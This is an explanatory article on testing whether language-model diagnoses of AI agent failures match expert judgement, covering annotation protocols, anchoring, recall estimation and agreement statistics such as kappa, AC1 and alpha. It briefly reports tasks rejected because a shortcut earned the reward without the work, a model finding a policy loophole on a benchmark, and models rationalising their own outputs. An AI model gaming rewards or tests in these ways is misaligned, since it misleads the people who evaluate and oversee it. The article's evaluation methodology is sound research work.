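# Do failure patterns found by AI match the vulnerabilities experts see, and how can the match be tested?

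## What does it mean for a machine's diagnosis to match an expert's?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to look things up, change records and respond to requests, sometimes over dozens of steps. Working out why an agent failed can mean reading a long record of a single run. Developers now give much of this reading to other language models, which report where the agent went wrong and which mistakes recur. Researchers can test whether these models find the same weaknesses an experienced person would, but they first have to decide what counts as the same weakness.

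Suppose an airline tests a customer-service agent that can look up bookings, change flights, pay refunds and transfer customers to human staff. After each test conversation, a program compares the booking database with its correct state and records a failure if the two differ. It records 200 failures. A language model and an expert who ran the airline's support desk for ten years each read the trace of every failed conversation (the full record of messages, tool calls and results). The expert does not see the model's report. Each reader labels every trace, marks the step where it went wrong, and lists the agent's weaknesses, starting with the most serious.

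Large collections of failed runs are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) draws on 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a public test in which simulated customers ask AI agents for flight changes, refunds and device repairs. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, including 393 in the airline part of the test.

Engineers will change the airline's agent based on one of the two diagnoses. If that diagnosis is wrong about the cause, the change can leave the weakness in place or add a new one, so the two diagnoses have to be compared first.

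### Failure patterns and vulnerabilities

A failure pattern, which many papers call a failure mode, is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described generally enough to cover many cases. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, give an example that would fit the airline, in which the agent treats a successful transfer to human staff as the end of the job and omits the required closing actions. Eight failures support that description. The description may be accurate without establishing whether the pattern matters.

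A vulnerability is a weakness that experts judge to be real and serious enough to call for action. The airline's expert would want to know whether the omitted closing actions are a defect in the agent or an oddity of the test's rules. She would also ask what the customer loses, given that a member of staff has already picked up the conversation, and whether the repair can wait. The description doesn't include any of these judgements about whether the problem is real, serious or urgent.

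Security specialists use the word more loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. One is "a weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse effect", which covers consequence but not urgency. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and defines "hazard", the safety engineers' word, in the same way. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats urgency separately, using its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* to sort software vulnerabilities into four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. A weakness marked Track needs no action for the time being, so in the narrower sense it would not yet be a vulnerability. The narrower sense suits a comparison of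 machines with experts because a machine can find a pattern unaided, but only expert judgement makes it a vulnerability.

### Five things that can match

The airline's two readers can agree or disagree about whether a case is a failure, how to label it, which step and cause produced it, which weaknesses belong on the overall list, and how severe each weakness is. Agreement on one question does not guarantee agreement on the others.

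A model and an expert can disagree about whether a case is a failure at all. Suppose the expert throws out 20 of the 200 traces because the agent served the customer correctly and the checking program was wrong. The model was given all 200 as failures and has named a fault in each one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, reports a real case in which the checker was wrong. A customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two flights remained, at \$402 and \$306, and the agent answered \$708. The official checker searched the reply for "1628" and recorded a failure, but expert reviewers passed the run.

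People can disagree about whether a model failed a test even when the answer key has no mistakes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that its Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a τ²-bench flight booking. The model failed the test as written but reached a better solution for the user, though an airline might well agree that this was a failure. Because of such cases, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checks whether a run really failed before diagnosing it. Its audit sorts 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures into agent failures, checker errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. Only the agent failures are then diagnosed. The audit looked at no recorded successes, so it cannot reveal failures that the checkers missed.

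A diagnosis's label usually comes from a taxonomy, a fixed set of named and defined failure patterns. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for instance, divides agent failures into reasoning, control flow (the order of steps and when to stop) and action. Two readers who agree that a run went wrong may still label it differently. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, five reviewers checked all 1,000 automatically generated runs and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on 5. Among the roughly 500 runs still judged unsafe, they corrected the finer labels on 129. They made 165 corrections to these labels, 67 of them to the failure mode.

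The breadth of the labels also matters, because broad labels are easier to agree on. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories, and 264 landed in "incomplete". When they grouped the same failures by cause, those 264 were spread over 163 groups. Two readers could label all 264 "incomplete" while having quite different mistakes in mind.

Two diagnoses can share a label but disagree about which step caused the failure. In one of the airline's traces, a customer with two bookings asks for a refund on one. At step 4 the agent opens the fare rules of the other booking, and at step 9 it tells the customer that the ticket is non-refundable. The model and the expert both label the trace "false information to customer", but the model marks step 9 and the expert marks step 4. An engineer who trusted the model might add an instruction to double-check statements about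 refunds, but the agent would still check them against the wrong fare rules.

This gap between symptom and origin is common enough to shape how researchers define the task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, defines it as finding the point at which failure became inevitable, and notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later. Sometimes no such point exists. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for answers over many steps, experts annotated 1,674 failed runs and kept 1,243. They discarded some runs because several independent errors carried similar weight and nobody could single out the critical step. On such a run, the machine and the expert may disagree only because there is no single correct answer.

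The expert's list of weaknesses for the airline has six entries, and the model's report has ten findings. Four findings match an entry exactly because they name the same root cause. One matches partially because it names the same area, refunds, but a different cause. The report misses the expert's top entry, that the agent changes bookings without confirming who is asking. The model correctly labelled each of the three traces with this problem "skipped a required step", but then merged them with the much larger group of omitted closing actions. A model can therefore label single cases correctly and still produce a poor list, or misplace the step in many traces and still name the right weakness overall. Some of the model's five extra findings may be trivial and some may be things the expert overlooked, but we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

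**Severity.** Both lists include the omitted closing actions. The model ranks them first because they appear in 60 traces, and the expert ranks them last because the customer is already talking to staff. The lists match exactly on the finding but give it opposite priorities. Frequency in a test set is a poor measure of severity. CISA bases its decisions on exploitation status, technical impact, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, how much essential work depends on the product, and the effect on public well-being. A trace holds little of that information. Experts can also differ about what they are rating. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that severity assessments must separate harm to individuals from harm to society.

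### How automated systems find failure patterns

The basic approach predates AI agents. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) grouped the inputs on which a classifier did badly and generated a description of each group. The method recovered 36% of 1,235 known weak spots. A year later, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* presented MultiMon, which used a language model to name the categories and found 14 systematic failures in CLIP, a widely used model that links text to images.

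Current systems still group errors by similarity. A program turns each failure into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and a clustering algorithm groups the failures whose embeddings are close together. Failures on similar subjects also have close embeddings, so the algorithm can group failures by topic, such as refund questions, when the developer wanted them grouped by type of mistake. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on single questions, reduces this problem by embedding each question together with a written account of the error.

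A language model then reads examples from each group and describes the pattern. ProbeLLM gives it typical failures from the centre of the group and others from the edge. It pairs each edge case with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, which helps keep the description from being too broad. In one resulting pattern, about database design, the tested model correctly creates a separate table for authors but also stores the author in the book table, so a change of name requires two updates. A language model can also skip the clustering, read traces one at a time, note what went wrong in each and merge the notes into a taxonomy.

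All of this presupposes a stock of failures, and an active search can produce one. ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones with checkable answers. Some of the new questions move to neglected topics, and others vary a question that has already proved fruitful. The questions form a tree, and the program decides which branch to extend by computing a score for each:

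score = E/N + β √(log Nₚ / N)

Here N is the number of new questions tried in the branch, E is the number the tested model got wrong, Nₚ is the number tried in the parent branch, and β is a constant. E/N is high where failures are frequent. The square-root term is high where few questions have been tried, and a larger β gives that term more weight. Because this kind of search targets failures, the number of cases behind a pattern depends on where the search went and doesn't indicate how often users would encounter the problem.

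Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. For DeepSeek-v3.2, it produced ten clusters of failures, compared with four from the existing benchmarks. For the five models with reported figures, between a third and a half of the cases did not fit any cluster. Five annotators, four doctoral students and one undergraduate in computer science, rated the descriptions on average 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence and 4.5 for diagnostic usefulness.

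ProbeAgent, from an overlapping team, extends the approach to agents, where each test needs a working environment and a program that checks the outcome. Huang and colleagues divide the work into three stages.

1. *Establish failures.* ProbeAgent builds a new test from a benchmark task. It admits the test only if a reference solution passes, doing nothing fails, and a separate reviewing model finds no defect. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the execution checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer another 638, most often because a shortcut earned the reward without the work. When the agent fails an admitted test, a language model records the wrong or missing action, the point in the task, the condition that triggered it, and a correction. In the authors' example, an agent computes a total and stops without saving the required report.
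2. *Test recurrence.* ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the surroundings. An analysis of a spreadsheet file might become a database query that also has to end in a saved file. If the same error recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings, the verdict is "agent behavior"; if it recurs in none, "task-specific".
3. *Discover patterns.* Finally it groups failures by cause and generates a description for each group, which must cover every member and exclude the most similar failures outside.

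ProbeAgent collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 combinations of model and supporting software, with tasks from 10 benchmarks. These fell into 565 groups, of which 536 received a description that passed the test in the third stage. However, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure, which is only a candidate pattern until the error recurs. The sibling tests were meant to check for recurrence, but they covered only some of the explanations. Of 94 explanations with at least three tested siblings, 20 met the standard for agent behavior, 26 recurred weakly and 48 did not recur. Those 48 may describe their own traces correctly without revealing anything general about the agent. Some of the tests were also faulty. A manual check of 20 environments found that 6 had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, so some of the recorded failures may not be real.

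For the human check, two annotators looked at 30 failures, each paired once with the description that ProbeAgent had assigned and once with a similar description from another group. On average they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. This is a match on labels, and the test was fairly demanding because the wrong descriptions resembled the right ones. But the annotators only judged descriptions they were given. Unlike the airline's expert, they did not draw up their own list of weaknesses from the same traces, and nobody asked them which of the 536 patterns were serious.

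## How do you get expert judgements worth comparing against?

The airline's expert can only test the machine's diagnosis if she finds the failures without its hints. A sound protocol starts by choosing the experts. They describe failures in their own words, agree on definitions, and then label cases independently and blind. They settle disagreements only after their agreement has been measured. The order matters because an expert who has seen the machine's labels cannot forget them, and a panel that has discussed a case can no longer give independent opinions on it.

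Labelling failures by hand is slow. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied tools that repair reported bugs in open-source software. Two annotators spent about 100 person-hours on an open reading of 50 failed runs. Four annotators then spent about 620 person-hours labelling 150 cases. Two people labelled each case, which took each of them roughly two hours, including discussion.

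### Choosing the experts

A panel for judging agent failures usually needs people who understand the customers and people who understand the software. The airline's support-desk veteran knows which mistakes hurt customers but may not be able to tell a malformed tool call from a server that was down, while a software engineer can tell those apart but may not know which mistakes matter to customers. A job title is weak evidence of either kind of knowledge, so candidates need to be tested. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage screening for people who could trace a failure to the step that caused it. The researchers advertised on the freelance site Upwork and interviewed candidates, who explained what the task meant and how they would approach a log. Candidates then annotated several test logs, which the researchers checked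 for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. Three people passed both stages.

If raters have different backgrounds, a study should report each group's agreement with the machine separately. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this for its six raters (the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two language models). A pooled figure would hide how much of the agreement was between models.

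Models can agree with each other on a reading that people don't share. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a crowd of human annotators label the same 200 excerpts from community conversations. They compared the labels with the F1 score, which is high only when a labeller finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones (1 is perfect). Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the crowd's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that models grading models can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgement. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, kept people involved in sorting the failures of security models because models tend to rationalise their own outputs.

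### Describing failures before seeing a taxonomy

People who work from a checklist tend to look for what is on it. If an AI wrote the checklist, a failure it missed may never come up, and the experts will seem to confirm that the list is complete. Asking experts to describe the problems they see in their own words, without a checklist, guards against this.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used it to test a taxonomy built largely by language models. The taxonomy came from 3,211 failed debates, in which several AI agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. A model summarised each debate and proposed tags for what went wrong. The researchers' pipeline then merged and clustered the tags into six broad categories with finer labels, such as "premature consensus" and "persistent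 wrong framing after correction".

Three annotators then each read 200 randomly chosen failed debates and described what had gone wrong, without seeing the taxonomy. When the researchers matched these descriptions to the taxonomy, 93.4% of the errors fitted a fine label and 98.1% fitted a broad category. The annotators then saw the taxonomy and assigned every label that applied. Their agreement was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for fine labels on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number either one used. After the researchers settled the differences, the automatic labels scored an F1 of 0.91 (broad) and 0.84 (fine) against the resulting labels.

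The first pair of figures shows that the taxonomy has categories for what people notice, but not that the pipeline found the same things in the same debates. If an annotator wrote that the agents gave in to the majority too early, and the pipeline labelled that debate "corrective signal ignored", the description would still count as covered. The F1 scores do compare labels debate by debate, but the broad one is less impressive than it looks because some categories apply to most failed debates. Failures to recover from an error appear in 94.9% of them and failures of consensus in 83.4%. Going by the published counts, a program that gave every debate the five most common categories, regardless of its content, would score about 0.77.

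The number of traces experts should read at this stage depends on how rare the failures they need to find are. Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their labelled debates and counted how many of the taxonomy's labels appeared. Samples of 50 debates contained every category at the upper two levels but only 81% of the finest labels. Reaching 95% took 500 debates, and 99% took 2,000. Liu and colleagues built their first list of categories from 50 runs and needed no new ones for the next 150 cases, which is consistent with 50 traces being enough to find common failures. A sample of that size can miss rare ones. The airline expert's top entry, changing bookings without confirming who is asking, occurs in 3 of the 200 failed traces, and an expert who read a random 50 would miss all three about 42% of the time.

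### Agreeing on definitions that keep moving

Open descriptions have to be turned into shared labels before anyone can count them, and people often disagree about the labels at first. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. Their taxonomy has 65 types of failure, and they also recorded who or what was responsible, the stage of work, and which of the agent's abilities was involved. In a pilot, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Most disagreements came from borderline cases and different interpretations of the finer labels.

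The researchers responded with boundary rules. If a tool call fails because the agent invented an argument, the agent is responsible, but if the request was valid and the service was down, the cause is external. Another rule assigns a failure to the stage that introduced the defect if there is evidence of it, and otherwise to the first visible sign. In the airline's refund trace, that rule would select step 4, where the agent opened the wrong fare rules, rather than step 9, where it misinformed the customer. Rules like this raise agreement partly because everyone follows the same convention, so it is worth checking that the convention suits the engineer who will use the labels.

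Giving experts definitions written in advance doesn't work, as Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, to grade a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues called *criteria drift*.

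Some participants wanted to add grading criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure what to do about names inside hashtags until the outputs handled them inconsistently: "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, which would have looked like reliable labelling in the statistics.

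*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives its criteria from the outputs because people cannot fully state them in advance. But reading more outputs doesn't always improve judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. They conflated separate criteria and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than by whether the sources were authentic or relevant.

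A practical approach is to revise the definitions during labelling and then freeze them. Each time Li and colleagues added, split, merged or renamed a failure type, they rechecked the records they had already labelled. They froze the taxonomy once rechecking turned up no more recurring failures without a label. Without the rechecking, early cases would be labelled under different definitions from later ones, and a model could lose points for applying the final definition correctly.

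### Labelling independently and blind

Blinding matters because people's judgements shift towards plausible suggestions, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues measured it with 410 crowdworkers. Five people labelled each excerpt from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, and the researchers kept a label if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels. GPT-4's labels scored an average F1 of 0.47 when compared with those of the unaided groups, but the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen them as text.

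Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't remove the effect. The suggestions also changed the results, with the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data going from 4 excerpts to 19. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would be less influenced. Until someone shows that they are, expert review of machine labels is poor evidence that the labels are right.

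Blinding can slow annotators down, though it's unclear by how much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators who labelled emotions in 40 text fragments took about 50% longer when they couldn't see the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers went back to having people correct the model's labels. Forty fragments are too few to show that blinding made no difference. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators were faster without a model's help. They took 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

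Li and colleagues show how to report a study in which a model took part in the labelling. One human annotator and DeepSeek-V3.1 both labelled the full dataset, and their kappa for failure type was 0.72 on the records from papers and 0.81 on those from GitHub. The researchers call this human–model agreement and don't offer it as evidence that people agree. To measure agreement between people, they had a second person with 14 years' experience in computer science practise on separate cases and then label a sample without seeing any earlier labels or model outputs. Kappa between the two people ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

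| Records | Responsibility | Stage of work | Agent ability | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 from papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

On the GitHub records, the first annotator agreed more with the model (0.81) than with another person (0.65) about the type of failure. The figures cover different numbers of cases, so the gap may not be exact. Anchoring is one possible explanation, since keyword searches and model suggestions had supplied candidate labels during the main annotation. If the researchers had published only the 0.81, readers would have overestimated how consistently two people working separately label the same records.

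### Settling disagreements, or keeping them

Agreement has to be measured before the experts confer, because the discussion is meant to settle their differences. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, three annotators first worked alone. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent responsible and 0.64 for the decisive step. They then discussed the traces until all three accepted the same answer. Liu and colleagues let each pair of annotators resolve its own differences and sent the unresolved cases, less than 8% of the total, to a group discussion in which a senior researcher made the final decision.

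Discussion works well when one reader has overlooked something, such as an error message at step 30, but less well when both readers have understood the trace and want different things from the agent. For example, In and colleagues describe one analyst who expects the agents to search the web first and another who is happy for them to start by writing code. Their experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, so the researchers kept every opinion and ranked the steps by the share of annotators who had marked them.

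Anyone who wants a single reference label must choose a rule for combining the experts' judgements, and the result can depend on that rule. Suppose three experts read one of the airline's traces. The first marks steps 4 and 9 as mistakes, the second marks only step 4, and the third marks steps 4, 6 and 9. The model marks steps 6 and 9.

| Rule | Reference | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| All experts marked the step | Step 4 | Finds 0 of 1 |
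| A majority marked it | Steps 4 and 9 | Finds 1 of 2 |
| Union of everything marked | Steps 4, 6 and 9 | Finds 2 of 3 |
| A match with any expert is enough | Each expert's own list | Passes |

The same thing happens in real data. When Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least three of five unaided crowd annotators chose it, the crowd confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels. The share fell to 24% when four had to choose the label and to 8% when all five did.

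The right rule for combining experts' marks depends on the use. The union, which counts every step that at least one expert marked, suits a search for dangerous weaknesses, where missing one is worse than wasting an hour. An engineer who can fix only a few things may prefer the steps that every expert marked. Because the union counts the most steps as correct, a model can score well by marking many steps unless the team also counts its wrong marks.

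Averaging raters' scores can hide their disagreement. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined a dataset in which six people rated how well programmers' notes described their changes to code. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes, yet the usual practice is to treat the median of the six scores as correct. This can lead a team to choose the wrong AI judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that standard validation methods can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one alternative methods would pick. It is safer to choose the rule for combining scores before looking at the model's results, and to publish the individual scores so that others can try a different rule.

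### Reading what the machine did not flag

Eight of the nine practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study checked their automatic tests mainly by looking at the outputs that had failed. This reveals false alarms but cannot reveal failures that the tests missed.

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and *recall* is the share of real failures that the AI judge flagged. Experts can estimate precision by reading only flagged cases, but to estimate recall they must also read unflagged ones. Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 of the airline's traces and flags 500. Experts read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces, each set chosen at random, and find 80 real failures in the first set and 2 in the second.

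- Precision is 80/100, or 80%, so about 400 of the 500 flagged traces are real failures.
- The 9,500 unflagged traces contain about 2% × 9,500 = 190 more.
- Recall is 400 / (400 + 190), or about 68%.

The 68% recall estimate rests on just two traces. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 100 runs from about 0.24% to 7.0%, so the judge could have missed anywhere from 23 to 669 failures. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 95%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the precision estimate. Reporting "68% recall" without the interval would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

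Reading more unflagged traces gives a more precise estimate of recall. If the experts read 1,000 of them and found 20 failures, the interval for recall would shrink to roughly 58% to 77%. At two hours a trace, the extra 900 would take one person 1,800 hours, though a yes-or-no verdict should be much quicker than the full diagnosis in Liu and colleagues' study. If the judge gives scores, experts can read more of the unflagged traces that came close to the threshold, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should get flagged and unflagged traces shuffled together, because knowing which is which is another source of anchoring. The sample also has to be random. If a team reviews only the findings that look most promising, as can happen with AI-found software flaws, the precision it measures is a poor guide to precision among the rest.

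The experts also have to know what counts as a real failure. Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35% each), but persistent wrong framing appeared in only 8% of successful debates, compared with 60% of failed ones. An expert who counted every slip in the airline's unflagged traces might report 90 failures in 100 instead of 2, and the judge's measured recall would fall sharply even though the judge hadn't changed.

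Li and colleagues sensibly had their second annotator read 50 steps without a failure alongside the failures. But they report no separate result for those steps, so their kappa values measure how well two people agree on the kind of failure, not on whether there was one.

### Fresh cases for testing, and when to test again

Developers usually improve a judge by comparing its labels with the experts' and rewriting its instructions where they differ. They can't then use the same cases to test how good the judge is. EvalGen has this weakness because it uses a person's grades to choose among candidate checks and then reports how well the chosen checks agree with those same grades. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed labels on 25 of 626 traces, covering rounds before and after the researchers optimised the labelling prompt. In the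 later round, the experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with each other on 92.6%. If the earlier reviews guided the new prompt and the later round reused the same traces, the 95.7% partly reflects that tuning.

The remedy is to set some expert-labelled cases aside until the judge is finished. Related cases must stay on the same side of the split. Li and colleagues took their failures from 467 GitHub discussions, 301 of which contained more than one, so a split by individual failure would have put near-copies on both sides. The test should also check the labels that go into the final result. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* does this because its pipeline combines several model decisions into each label, and the combination can be wrong even when most of the decisions are right.

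One of Shankar and colleagues' participants asked how to maintain such checks over time. The clearest reason to repeat them is a change in the judge, which can happen unintentionally when its model is updated or its prompt is edited. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates both changes, first by switching to a smaller model, then by keeping the model but instructing it to pick the lower score when two seem equally suitable. Either change could make an unchanged agent appear to have got worse. A team can catch this by keeping a fixed set of expert-labelled traces and rerunning the judge on it after every update. Because the traces stay the same, any shift in scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the judge.

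That fixed set won't help when the agent changes. Suppose the airline's next agent fails half as often, while the judge still catches 68% of failures and raises false alarms at the same rate. Precision then falls from 80% to about 66%, because there are fewer real failures to catch but just as many false alarms. The new agent may also fail in ways that the taxonomy doesn't cover. Li and colleagues tested their frozen taxonomy on 69 failures from later papers and could classify 68. The remaining one, "context collapse", may need a new type.

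A new kind of task can change the mix of failures even more. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, calculation or representation errors appeared in 25.9% of failures on financial questions and 2.7% of failures on other tasks. Experts who had checked a judge only on the other tasks would have seen very few of these errors, so their good opinion of it would give a bank very little evidence that it works on financial questions.

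## Which statistics measure agreement on the same cases?

Once experts and a model have labelled the same traces with the same categories, the simplest comparison is the share of traces on which their labels match. When failures are rare, that share can be high even if the two disagree about which traces contain failures, because both leave most traces unmarked. Statisticians have devised several corrections for this, but the same labels can show excellent agreement under one and mediocre agreement under another.

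### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the number of cases with matching labels divided by the total number of cases. Cohen's kappa compares it with the agreement two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is raw agreement and Pₑ is chance agreement. For each category, the share of cases that one labeller put in it is multiplied by the share that the other put in it, and Pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. It applies to two labellers who each give every case exactly one label.

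Suppose the model and the expert each read 100 of the airline's traces and mark those in which the agent gave the customer false information. They mark 5 of the same traces, each marks 5 more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the other 85, so they agree on 90%. Two people who each marked 10% of the traces at random would be expected to agree on 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 82%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If false information were more common and each marked half the traces, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

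| False information is… | Both mark | Model only | Expert only | Neither | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| rare, and the model marks nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |

This drop, often called the kappa paradox, is usually justified for failure patterns. The model finds 45 of the expert's 50 cases when false information is common, but only 5 of 10 when it is rare. When it is rare, a model that marks nothing also reaches 90% agreement, but its kappa is 0.

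Kappa can be 0 even when two annotators agree on 99 of 100 cases, if one of them gave every case the same label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 on sets where one annotator did this. In such sets, a kappa of 0 means that the sample had too little variety to test either annotator.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 AI judges with reference labels on MT-Bench, a test in which judges choose the better of two chatbot conversations. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Balanced labels would narrow the gap by lowering chance agreement, although the paper names them as its cause. Gemini's two figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, which is too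 high for two equally common labels.

Kappa also needs a confidence interval. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists this among good reporting practices. The kappa of 0.44 in the airline example has a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73, which is wide because so few traces were marked.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to the way kappa estimates chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises his argument that the formula treats every label as if the labellers had assigned it at random. The airline's expert left 90 traces unmarked because she had read them and found no false information, so it seems harsh to attribute so much of the agreement to chance.

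Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but assumes that labellers guess on only some of the cases, as if by tossing a coin. It takes an even split of labels as a sign of guessing. For yes-or-no labels:

AC1 = (Pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the shares of cases that the two labellers marked. In the airline example with rare failures, π is 0.10 and γ is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88. With common failures, AC1 is 0.80. AC1 is therefore higher for the model that found half of the expert's cases than for the one that found nine tenths.

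Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this reversal to γ, the probability that two independent labellers would *disagree*. As failures become rarer, γ shrinks and AC1 rises. In their example, two raters each mark 90% of the cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. The airline model that marks nothing has an AC1 of 0.89, slightly higher than that of the model that finds half the cases.

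Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample, which is a practical advantage. They recommend treating the coefficients as answers to different questions and choosing the main one before seeing which looks best. AC1 is a poor main measure for rare failures because the task is to find those failures. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* cites a contrary argument from Kraemer and colleagues (2002) that reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike. A sample with more failures would help more than a different formula. Publishing the four counts is easy and lets readers calculate every coefficient themselves.

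### More than two labellers, or several labels per trace

A panel of three experts needs a statistic that covers them all. Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to larger panels by pooling everyone's labels to estimate how common each category is. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels, which matters when no expert has time to read every trace. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

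Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels given to the same case. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of case. In the airline example with rare failures, Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is 0.181, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. With two labellers, simple categories and no missing labels, it hardly matters whether a study reports alpha or kappa.

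Alpha also lets researchers define disagreement to suit the labels, which helps when a trace can have several. Suppose the airline's taxonomy has 20 labels, and the expert gives one trace "false information to customer" and "opened the wrong record", while the model gives it only the first. Hamming distance is the share of labels on which two raters made different decisions, here 1 in 20, so they agree on 95%. The Jaccard index counts only labels that at least one rater used, so agreement is 1 in 2, or 50%. Adding 20 irrelevant labels to the taxonomy would raise Hamming agreement to 97.5% but leave the Jaccard index at 50%. MASI is a version of the Jaccard index with an extra penalty, which is smaller when one rater's labels are a subset of the other's.

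Menzner and Leidner say that Hamming distance is appropriate when the absence of a label is informative, as on an aircraft inspection checklist where engineers consider every box. Experts choosing from a long taxonomy of failures may never consider most of its categories, so a measure based on overlap is usually safer.

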